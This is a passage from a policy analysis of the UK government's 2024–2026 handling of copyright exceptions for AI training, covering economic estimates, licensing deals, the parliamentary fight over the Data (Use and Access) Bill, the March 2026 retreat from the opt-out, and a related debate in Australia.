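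The creative industries' total has a similar problem, because £62 billion of the £146 billion they contributed in 2024 came from software and computer services, a category that includes much of the AI sector. Without that category, the total is £84 billion. Comparing £146 billion for copyright owners with £12 billion for the AI companies that want to copy their works therefore counts some AI companies on both sides.

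#### What changed after 2024

Between 2024 and 2026 the government became less confident about how the exception would affect licensing. In 2024 the Intellectual Property Office said the effect on licensing revenue was uncertain, but it still expected licensing activity to increase. By 2026 the government thought the effect on the licensing market could be positive or negative. The consultation had exposed a disagreement over how many works right holders would reserve from AI training, and nobody had the data to resolve it.

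The estimate of the burden on creators also changed. In 2024 the office thought that setting up the opt-out could cost businesses "in the order of millions of pounds on aggregate". A total of £10 million, split equally among the about 265,000 creative businesses it counted, would come to less than £40 each, which seems too little to cover learning a technical standard and applying it to a back catalogue. In 2026 the department gave no new total, but found that option 3 would impose higher compliance costs on right holders than any other option. It listed the time needed to learn, set up and maintain the system, and to check whether developers complied. These costs would have fallen hardest on small firms, and 93% of creative businesses have fewer than ten employees.

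Developers would have had costs too. They might have had to check their datasets for new rights reservations before each training run, though companies that already did this for the EU would have paid little extra.

### Who would have kept the money?

A licence fee is a transfer from one business to another, so its effect on the national economy depends partly on where the two businesses are. When a British start-up avoids paying a British publisher, the money stays in the country and both save the cost of negotiating, but the UK loses the income if the company that avoids paying is American.

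Most of the buyers are currently American. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology cites research by CREATe that identified 14 major deals in 2024 with content owners whose parent companies were British. (The department counted the Financial Times as British, although it has a Japanese owner.) Only four AI companies, all based in the US, made these deals. The department therefore expected foreign firms to keep most of the fees that creators would lose under option 2. The same would apply to any fees lost under option 3, which weakens the argument that the UK as a whole would gain from cheaper training data.

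An exception might also have affected how much creators compete with AI output, but the department thought UK copyright law might have little influence on that competition. Illustrators compete with image generators trained in America whether or not Parliament permits training in Britain. Only option 1 was meant to control those models.

### Outside economic studies

Several studies support looser copyright rules. Palmedo, an American academic, found in 2017 that technology and hardware companies in countries with fair use spent 5.25% more on research and development than those in countries with stricter rules. In 2025, Peukert linked broader exceptions to more AI patents and new AI organisations. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body for technology companies, presented research showing that countries with flexible copyright rules attract more AI investment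 than similar economies. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology warned that the CCIA's comparison did not prove causation. The US, for instance, has fair use, but it also has more investors and a bigger market.

The consultancy Europe Economics surveyed 500 people in the UK's AI industry for the CCIA, including developers and investors, and concluded that keeping current UK law would limit future investment. Of those surveyed, 83% thought transparency rules would probably delay new services. Respondents had an interest in giving these answers, since most would prefer cheaper data and fewer rules. They may also act differently from how they predicted.

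Research on the other side focuses on the supply of new work. Goldberg and Lam suggested in 2025 that very permissive copyright could weaken the incentive to create and so reduce the human work available for future models. Using a theoretical model, Yang and Zhang found that lenient copyright can improve AI without reducing the incentive to create when plenty of suitable material already exists, but that it discourages the new work later models need when material is scarce. By this reasoning, free access does more damage in journalism, which has to be new, than in cat pictures, which are already plentiful.

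Think tanks disagreed about how requiring licences for everything would affect AI adoption in the UK. The Centre for British Progress predicted a large reduction, while the Social Market Foundation expected adoption to "continue apace" whatever the UK decided. The outcome depends largely on whether developers would withhold their models, which neither think tank could test.

Nearly all this research concerns fair use, broad exceptions or full licensing. The most direct attempt to value an opt-out came from Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief for the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank. Meta financed the project. Biga, an economist at Krakow University of Economics, studied the EU and estimated how much extra GDP different rules would allow by 2035, compared with a system in which developers always need prior permission:

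- An exception with no restrictions would add €1.2 trillion.
- The EU's opt-out would add €942 billion, or 79% of that.
- The remaining €258 billion is the price of letting creators reserve their rights.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. In Biga's central scenario, a permission system "would substantially slow down" AI development, so any looser rule produces a large gain. The estimate also applies to a bloc that already has an opt-out and might abandon it, whereas the UK was considering introducing one. Under current law, British firms can use models trained abroad, so the UK already has many of the AI benefits that a permission system might put at risk.

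Biga makes a useful point about "balance", a word the British government also used. Easier access to training data reduces the direct benefits to the people who own it, so a country has to choose how much of one to give up for the other. Biga adds that copyright would still protect creators against infringing output. That is true, but it does not help an illustrator who objects to her work being used for training without her permission.

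### What AI companies pay for content

The licensing market is hard to measure because most contracts are private. CREATe counted the deals that companies announced between March 2023 and February 2025. News publishers accounted for 68% of them, image suppliers for 14% and academic publishers for 7%. OpenAI and Perplexity announced more deals than Amazon, Apple, Google or Meta, perhaps because the larger companies could collect data from their own services.

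The UK government gives these reported values:

| Seller | Reported value |
|---|---|
| News Corp, in a deal with OpenAI | About £40 million a year |
| Smaller news publishers | Around £4 million a year |
| Taylor & Francis (academic) | At least $10 million |
| Wiley (academic), in several deals | $21–23 million |
| HarperCollins (books) | $5,000 a title, split equally between author and publisher |

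Many of these agreements give access to private or paywalled material, so they are weak evidence of what developers would pay for drawings that anyone can download. Public content can also be sold if its owner can restrict access. Reddit, for example, stopped letting crawlers collect its users' posts freely and then sold access to Google and OpenAI.

The largest figure is the £335 million that UK academic publishers earned from commercial data mining licences in 2021, according to the Publishers' Association. The government suggests that this income may have come from many small purchases by commercial research organisations. The figure is the industry's own, but it shows that an established market existed before developers began announcing AI training deals.

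Option 2 threatened that income much more than option 3 did. Under option 2's broad exception, a drug company that subscribed to a journal could have mined it without buying a separate licence. Under option 3, the publisher could have opted out and gone on charging. Academic publishers have the staff and systems to do this, so they are one group on the creators' side that the opt-out would have served fairly well.

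#### The market in 2026

The licensing market has grown since the consultation. In March 2026 the Publishers' Association published a study of book and journal licensing, which traced data mining licences back a decade and AI training deals to 2023, according to CEPIC's *Content Superpower* (2026). STM's *UK Publishers Association publishes comprehensive account of AI content licensing* reports that the number of publishers selling such licences was expected to almost double during the year. The association also said uncertainty over the government's consultation had held the market back, according to Research Information's *Publishers call for AI transparency and copyright protection*. If that is right, the proposal cost publishers licensing income even though it never became law.

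*Outsell AI Licensing Deal Tracker* (Logue, 2026) had recorded more than 90 publicly disclosed licensing deals by June 2026. Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) separately counted 48 in news, 16 in music and audio, and 12 in images and video. Some of the music deals followed lawsuits, including Universal's and Warner's agreements with the AI music company Udio.

Developers are also making more deals for attribution or live access to content. Media and the Machine counted 2 such deals in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025, and projected 34 for 2026. A chatbot needs live access to answer questions about today's news, because an old training set doesn't include it. The exception would have covered some of the copying involved, but the publishers who sell this access are also those most likely to block crawlers and opt out. Option 3 therefore probably posed the least risk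 to the fastest-growing part of the market, provided that developers respected the opt-outs.

Licensing deals do not always last. In December 2025, Disney agreed to let OpenAI's video service, Sora, use more than 200 of its characters for three years. OpenAI closed Sora in March 2026, which effectively ended the arrangement, according to Lewis Silkin's *Copyright owners v AI developers the emerging trends* (2026).

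In October 2026 Reach, which owns the Daily Mirror, gave Google enhanced rights to its UK and Irish news and agreed to experiment with AI (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Reach signs Google AI partnership for UK and Irish news content*). Other publishers are trying to bargain from a stronger position. The New York Times joined SPUR, a publishers' coalition that wants common standards for licensing deals (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*), and the owner of the Daily Mail joined SPUR's board in November (Owen, 2026, *Daily Mail joins the coalition of publishers taking on AI news scrapers*). Some publishers prefer to sue. The latest entries in *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) include a case that Canadian publishers have brought against Anthropic.

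### Why individual creators see little of the money

Large right holders have big catalogues, can restrict access to them and can afford to sue. Most individual creators have none of these advantages. Their work is also easier to replace, because a developer that needs a million illustrations can usually do without any one illustrator's work.

The amounts per work are also tiny. If the hypothetical company from the discussion of transparency paid £10 million for its 200 million pictures, each picture would earn 5p. The photographer with 40 pictures would get £2, which is less than it would cost her to negotiate the licence. HarperCollins authors got much more, $2,500 a book, because a publisher negotiated for them and books are longer and scarcer than photographs.

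A deal with a publisher may also bring nothing to the people who did the work. The European's *AI firms are paying millions for journalism* cites a 2024 CREATe study in which 93% of freelance journalists said they had never received income from platform licensing deals. The figure covers deals with online platforms in general, not AI licensing specifically, but it suggests freelancers cannot count on a share. The Council of Music Makers wanted developers to be required to get "explicit, specific and meaningful" consent from the original creators, so that companies could not rely on old contracts.

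Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for licensed training, told a UK Parliament committee that AI companies had made at least 30 "massive deals" before 2025 began, and that he knew privately of many more. Reema Selhi, of the artists' collecting society DACS, told the committee that the licensing market was "not giving the value back to creative rights holders—yet". Both accounts can be right because AI companies deal mainly with a few large sellers.

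For most individual creators, then, option 3 would have taken away little existing AI income. But it would have removed their automatic right to refuse AI training on their work, and with it the chance to be paid if a market for that work developed later.

Collective licensing is the most plausible way to create such a market, because a collecting society spreads the cost of negotiating and has more bargaining power than any one artist. UK societies represent over 600,000 right holders and distributed more than £2.5 billion in 2024–25. But option 3 would have made collective licences harder to sell, because a society could have charged only for reserved works while developers used the rest for free.

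Developers have shown limited enthusiasm for collective licences. Anthropic told the consultation that they could reduce transaction costs but raised "many questions and potential problems". Meta warned that pressure to use them would make the UK "highly unattractive". Some right holders also had doubts. The BPI said record companies earned far more from selling licences directly.

In April 2025 the Copyright Licensing Agency and two partner organisations announced a collective licence for generative AI training, planned for release in the third quarter of that year. Northridge Law's *Legal Update*, written after the government's report of March 2026, found that the licence had still not appeared. In June 2026 the agency and its Australian counterpart agreed to exchange rights for a narrower use, putting copyright works into prompts for AI tools at work (Copyright Agency, 2026). The Australian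 body was still consulting its members about licences for developing models. In October Dame Caroline Dinenage, chair of the House of Commons committee on culture and media, asked the creative industries minister what the government was doing to support collective licensing, "including for smaller and independent creators".

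## Why did the government stop preferring the opt-out?

The government stopped preferring option 3 on 18 March 2026, fifteen months after announcing the preference. By then musicians, authors and newspapers had campaigned against the plan, and the House of Lords had defeated ministers five times over AI and copyright. Few AI companies wanted option 3 either, so ministers had hardly any supporters when the opposition grew.

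### The campaign of early 2025

The protest peaked on 25 February 2025, the day the consultation closed. Every national newspaper ran the slogan "Make It Fair" on its front page, in a campaign led by the News Media Association (Ponsford, 2026, *UK Government Backs down on plan to weaken copyright*). On the same day, more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush and Annie Lennox, released *Is This What We Want?*, an album of recordings of empty studios. Its track titles together read "The British government must not legalise music theft to benefit AI companies". Ed Newton-Rex, the campaigner for licensed training, organised the album.

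Elton John and Paul McCartney also spoke out. Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, mentioned both in an interview with ALCS, the authors' collecting society (*Dame Caroline Dinenage MP*, 2026), but said the "sheer depth and breadth" of concern among creators generally had struck her more.

Newspapers own many copyrights, so they were campaigning for themselves as well as for illustrators and songwriters. Their front pages can't have affected the consultation result much, because they appeared on the last day for responses. They probably had more effect on Parliament, which was already considering a data bill.

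### The fight over the data bill

The Data (Use and Access) Bill dealt mostly with other matters, such as digital identity checks and the sharing of customer data, and never contained the opt-out exception. A news report, *UK reverses course on AI copyright position after backlash* (2026), nevertheless described the bill as the law that would have let AI companies train without consent. Baroness Kidron, the crossbench peer who had compared the opt-out to shoplifting, used the bill to press for disclosure without a new exception, an option the consultation had not offered.

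The Lords passed Baroness Kidron's first amendments to the Data (Use and Access) Bill on 28 January 2025, by 145 votes to 126, while the consultation was still open. The amendments would have required developers offering a model in the UK to follow UK copyright law, wherever they had trained it. Developers would also have had to identify their crawlers and disclose what they had copied. This was close to the consultation's option 1, which required licensing in all cases, with transparency added. The government used its large majority in the Commons to remove the amendments.

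Kidron then narrowed her demand. On 12 May the Lords voted by 272 to 125 for an amendment that dealt only with transparency. It would have required ministers to make rules obliging developers to tell right holders which works they had used. The Commons rejected it two days later, on the ground that it would involve public spending. Both Houses must agree on a bill's text before it can become law, so the bill went back and forth between them, a process known as "ping pong". The Lords passed reworded versions on 19 May, 2 June and 4 June, and the Commons rejected each one.

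Ministers argued that a bill about data was the wrong place to settle the question, and that they should decide on disclosure together with licensing and technical standards. Kidron's supporters answered that developers were copying works in the meantime, and that creators could not enforce the existing law without knowing what had been copied. The ministers had a stronger case for delaying the details of disclosure than for delaying the duty to disclose. Nearly all respondents to the consultation, including many technology firms, thought developers should reveal something, though they disagreed widely about how much. Parliament could have imposed a duty to disclose and left the level of detail to later rules, which is roughly what Kidron proposed.

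#### What the Act required

The Lords gave way in June, and the bill became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 on 19 June. In return the government accepted three duties:

| Section | What the government had to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 135 | Publish an economic impact assessment of the four options in the consultation | 18 March 2026 |
| 136 | Publish a report on the use of copyright works in developing AI | 18 March 2026 |
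| 137 | Give Parliament a statement on its progress with both documents | 18 December 2025 |

Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright* (2026) describes this as a compromise between the two Houses. Ministers first offered to report within a year, then shortened that to nine months and added the progress statement during the last rounds. Section 136 also listed the report's subjects: developers' access to data, transparency, technical standards, licensing and enforcement.

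Kidron lost on the main issue, since none of these sections requires an AI company to disclose anything. But the Act meant that ministers could no longer prefer option 3 based on an assessment that rated no other option. They had to compare it publicly with the alternatives by a fixed date, and respond to evidence that it might not bring in much investment.

### Ministers change their tone

Ministers had begun to back away from the opt-out before the Act passed. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary who launched the consultation, came to regret naming a preferred option at the outset. Liz Kendall replaced him in September 2025. Two months later she said she wanted to "reset" the debate and sympathised with artists who wanted to be paid for their work.

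The progress statement followed on 15 December 2025, three days before the deadline. It reported that 3% of online responses supported option 3, which made the preference harder to defend, but it did not announce a new policy. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which had held its own inquiry into AI and copyright, published its report early in March 2026. Ministers promised to consider the committee's findings carefully in their later work. The statutory deadline for their own report was only days away, so they had little time to consider the findings in it.

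### The decision of 18 March 2026

The UK government announced that "a broad copyright exception with opt-out" was "no longer the government's preferred way forward". Kendall told Parliament in a written statement the same day that the government "no longer has a preferred option", Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026) reported. City AM's *Government drops AI copyright opt-out plan after industry backlash* quoted her explanation that the original plan "was overwhelmingly rejected".

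The government gave three reasons. The first was opposition, mainly from the creative industries but also from AI companies and researchers who thought the plan too restrictive to make the UK competitive.

The second reason was a lack of evidence. Ministers did not know how much investment a change in the law would attract, how much the country would gain from that investment, or what would happen to the licensing market. They also thought it was unclear how copyright affects the everyday use of AI, particularly as businesses hand more work to autonomous agents.

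The third reason was that the law and the market were still changing abroad. American courts had yet to settle how far fair use covers training, EU courts were still interpreting the exception that option 3 was modelled on, and the EU was reviewing its transparency rules. A British exception might therefore look generous or strict in a few years, depending on decisions made elsewhere.

Opposition was probably the decisive reason. The evidence was just as thin, and the law abroad also unsettled, when ministers preferred option 3 in December 2024. They learned only afterwards how few people supported their compromise. The other two reasons help explain why the government did not choose a replacement. If opposition had been the only problem, it could have adopted option 1, which most respondents wanted.

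#### What the decision did not settle

The government was firmer about some options than others, and it attached "at this time" to two of its refusals:

| Option | Position in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| 0. Do nothing | Continues until Parliament passes a new law |
| 1. Licensing in all cases | No change to copyright law for models trained abroad "at this time", and no case for narrowing the existing exceptions |
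| 2. Broad exception | Not to go forward "at this time" |
| 3. Exception with opt-out | No longer preferred |

The government's March 2026 wording rejected option 2 more definitely than option 3, the opt-out. The government said it would not take option 2 forward for now, but said only that option 3 was no longer its preferred option. A minister could therefore revive the opt-out without contradicting that wording, though the politics would be difficult. The government also said it would not change copyright law until it was confident that any change would meet its objectives for the economy and for UK citizens.

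The government repeated its 2024 worry that stricter rules on models trained abroad would drive developers out of the British market. It preferred to let the courts finish interpreting the current law in the Getty case. It also hoped that foreign rulings and new deals would lead companies to license more British work without action by Parliament. That may happen, but British creators' income would then depend on courts and legislatures they cannot influence.

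### What ministers proposed instead

Most of the programme was further study. Officials would gather evidence on how copyright affects the development and use of AI, follow litigation and licensing abroad, and consider other kinds of reform. They would also work with other countries, including through the World Intellectual Property Organization, to bring national rules closer together.

The government agreed with right holders that more transparency would help them assert their rights, but it proposed only to develop best practice with industry and experts, which might then inform legislation. It took much the same approach to opt-out signals and other technical tools. These measures would depend on developers' cooperation, and the largest companies' record under the EU's disclosure rules before August 2026 gives creators little reason to expect it.

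The government decided not to intervene in licensing "at this stage". Many respondents had asked it to make developers disclose their sources and then leave buyers and sellers to agree a price, but it did not require disclosure. It offered to help people obtain valuable datasets, including through a planned marketplace called the Creative Content Exchange. It would also look for obstacles that right holders face in enforcing their rights, and would consider a regulator only if Parliament legislated on transparency or similar measures.

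The government's firmest proposal was about AI output, not training. It still planned to abolish the protection for computer-generated works, because respondents had supplied no good evidence that the protection was useful. Works that people make with AI's help would stay protected. The government also planned to look at a new right against digital replicas, or deepfakes, and to develop best practice on labelling AI-generated material.

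### The alternatives left open

#### An exception for research or the public interest

The word "broad" in the March decision left room for a narrower exception. Respondents had suggested one more often than any other alternative to the four options. The government described how it might work but did not commit to it.

A research exception would let people mine works for science and research, including some commercial research, but not to produce material that competes with the originals. Suppose a British company subscribes to several hundred medical journals and wants to fine-tune a model on them to look for new drugs. At present it needs a licence. Under the exception it could train the model without one, if it had lawful access to the papers. A start-up building an image generator could not use the same exception to copy an illustrator's drawing.

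This would be much better than option 3 for most artists, because they would not have to do anything to keep the right to refuse. The government expected the main beneficiaries to be small British firms, researchers and users of specialised AI. It expected developers of large general-purpose models to keep training in the United States.

The distinction between analysing works and generating new ones is hard to apply because one language model can do both. The drug company's model might find a pattern across 10,000 papers, which is clearly analysis. It might also summarise a single paper so well that somebody reads the summary instead of buying the paper. The government thought the exception could help researchers find and analyse information in papers they had lawfully accessed, but probably would not cover summaries of news and similar online content. A workable law would need rules for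 summaries of scientific papers, and for companies that train a model for research and then sell it for something else. The second problem already exists under section 29A.

Academic publishers have the most to lose from a focused exception. The government expected it to have only a limited effect on licensing income, chiefly because it would exclude models that produce "lookalike" material. But commercial research organisations are among the likely buyers of these publishers' data mining licences. The publishers could have opted out under option 3, whereas under a focused exception they might have to recover the lost income through subscription prices, unless the law let them forbid mining by contract. A focused exception could therefore be worse for journal publishers than option 3, even though it does the least harm to illustrators.

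The government's other suggestion was an exception for uses in the public interest. Its example was software that finds harmful material online, because such software has to take in and analyse all the relevant content to work properly. Some public bodies had told the government they worried about infringing copyright when using AI to analyse documents.

Any such exception would still require lawful access, and the government suggested making clear that this excludes pirated copies. That would close the gap in option 3 for novels and photographs that someone else had put online without permission. But it might hinder safety tools, because harmful files are sometimes also unlawful copies. Parliament would need to decide whether developers may copy illegal uploads to train tools that detect them.

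#### Paying creators through a statutory licence

Some respondents proposed a broad exception combined with compulsory payment, but this had less support. India is considering such a scheme. According to the UK government, an Indian government department published a working paper in December 2025 proposing that developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, for any purpose, and that right holders could not opt out. Developers would owe royalties once they commercialised their systems. A government agency would collect the money and pass it to collecting societies, which would distribute it to right holders. India consulted on the plan until 6 February 2026.

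A levy would work in a similar way, but the money could come from sources other than a licence. Nicola Searle of Goldsmiths, University of London, suggested advertising revenue, subscriptions or retail prices.

Both schemes would deal with one of the problems option 3 left unsolved. An illustrator who had never heard of robots.txt could still receive a payment, and a developer would not have to find her and negotiate with her. But she could not refuse, so neither scheme would satisfy creators who objected to training without consent. The payment for each picture would probably be tiny, as it is under ordinary licences, and the societies would deduct their costs first.

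The British government raised two other objections. The first was that many right holders and developers prefer exclusive deals, which a licence open to everyone would undermine. This is the more serious objection for large publishers and picture agencies, which can charge more for material that a buyer's competitors don't have. The second was that the two sides would find it hard to agree on a fair rate. Other collective licences have the same problem, and countries often leave such disputes to a tribunal.

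### How people reacted

Creators' organisations welcomed the decision. Tom Kiehl, chief executive of UK Music, called it "a major victory" and promised to work with the government on what came next, according to *UK reverses course on AI copyright position after backlash*. The same report said the government had not really taken a new position.

Lawyers were more reserved. The law firm MFMac (2026) wrote that people saw the change as a victory for the creative industries but that it left policy "unsettled". In *Opted out* (2026), Osborne Clarke told clients that ministers had made no concrete policy decisions and that "all options remain on the table". Slaughter and May found the retreat unsurprising given what the government had already acknowledged.

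The decision disappointed technology firms that had told the consultation they needed an exception to train in the UK, and small firms had the most reason to complain. The largest developers lost much less, because they could keep training in the US and selling their services in Britain, with no new British disclosure rules and no British copyright conditions on imported models. For them, the result was better than option 1 and required less disclosure than option 3 might have.

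Creators had therefore won an argument about a future exception but gained no new way to enforce their existing rights. The continued uncertainty may also cost them money. The Society of Authors had told the consultation that the options were creating uncertainty, with a "direct adverse impact" on the market for licences. Withdrawing the preference reduced that uncertainty, but some remained because the government kept every option open.

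### What has happened since March 2026

No change to copyright law has followed, and responsibility within government has become harder to trace. In July 2026 Kanishka Narayan, who works from the Cabinet Office, became the UK's first Cabinet-level AI minister. The announcement did not mention intellectual property (World IP Review, *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK’s first Cabinet-level AI Minister*, 2026). In September Narayan (2026) wrote to a Commons committee that the government's "overriding priority" was the safety and security of the British people. His letter did not mention copyright, but the committee had asked about AI regulation in general, so the omission doesn't prove that he had no role in copyright policy.

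Phelan's petition to Parliament, *Protect creators' rights*, opened in April and asked for a legal duty on developers to disclose the copyright works they train on. In August it passed 10,000 signatures, the number at which the government replies. The reply came from a different department, the newly named Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

In its reply of 27 August, the department neither accepted nor rejected the duty. It said it was considering what information creators would find useful and what developers could reasonably provide, as part of a review of how creators control their work online. The outcome would help it decide whether the government had any role, including whether to legislate as Phelan proposed. The department also mentioned a working group for small and independent creative organisations. More than a year after the Lords last voted for a disclosure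 duty, the government was still working on the questions it had put to the public in December 2024.

On 13 October Dinenage wrote to Ian Murray, the creative industries minister, to ask who was in charge. She said it was unclear which minister and which department led on AI and copyright after the reorganisation. Her other questions included several about promised work:

- The consultation on digital replicas had been due in summer 2026. When would it open?
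- Had the government set up its taskforce on labelling AI-generated content, and did it still expect an interim report in the autumn?
- When would it publish the review of creators' control over their works, which was to cover technical standards and transparency?

Dinenage also asked how the government would make sure its AI strategy reflected copyright and creators' interests, and she wanted answers by 30 October. No reply appears to have been published by early December.

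The delays matter most for transparency. Creators need to know what developers have copied to enforce their existing rights, whereas the consultation on digital replicas concerns a possible new right. The review was also the government's main response to calls for a legal duty instead of voluntary practice.

### Australia considers a similar idea

The British debate has since become an example in Australia. The Australian government ruled out a data mining exception in October 2025, and in July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that using Australian work to train AI without the artist's control was "theft". Two months later, Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) reported that his government was considering allowing training on local content after all.

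All 23 members of the UK's Creators' Rights Alliance signed a letter on 22 October opposing an Australian copyright exception for AI training. In *Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government* (2026), they described the exception as an opt-out and urged Australia to learn from the British plan, which they said ministers had taken "off the table". That phrase overstates what the UK decided. The members had a practical interest in Australian law because copyright depends on where the copying happens, so an Australian exception could let developers train there on British work.

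Australia may not be considering an opt-out like Britain's. The News Media Alliance (2026), an American publishers' association, and other right holders wrote to Albanese about reports of a legal "safe harbor" for developers that pay into a fund or reach a set number of deals with right holders. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026) wrote on 2 November that Australia had released no draft law and was considering statutory licensing, licensing quotas and *extended collective licensing*.

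Extended collective licensing may explain why some people call the plan an opt-out. A collecting society negotiates a licence that also covers creators who never joined it, and those who object usually have to withdraw. This puts the burden on people who don't want to take part, as option 3 does, but unlike option 3 it provides for paying those who do nothing, if the society can find them.

On 24 November an Australian parliamentary inquiry backed finding a new way to pay artists for the use of their work in AI training, according to Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026). The opposition Coalition supported the governing Labor party, but the music industry still opposed any change to the law.
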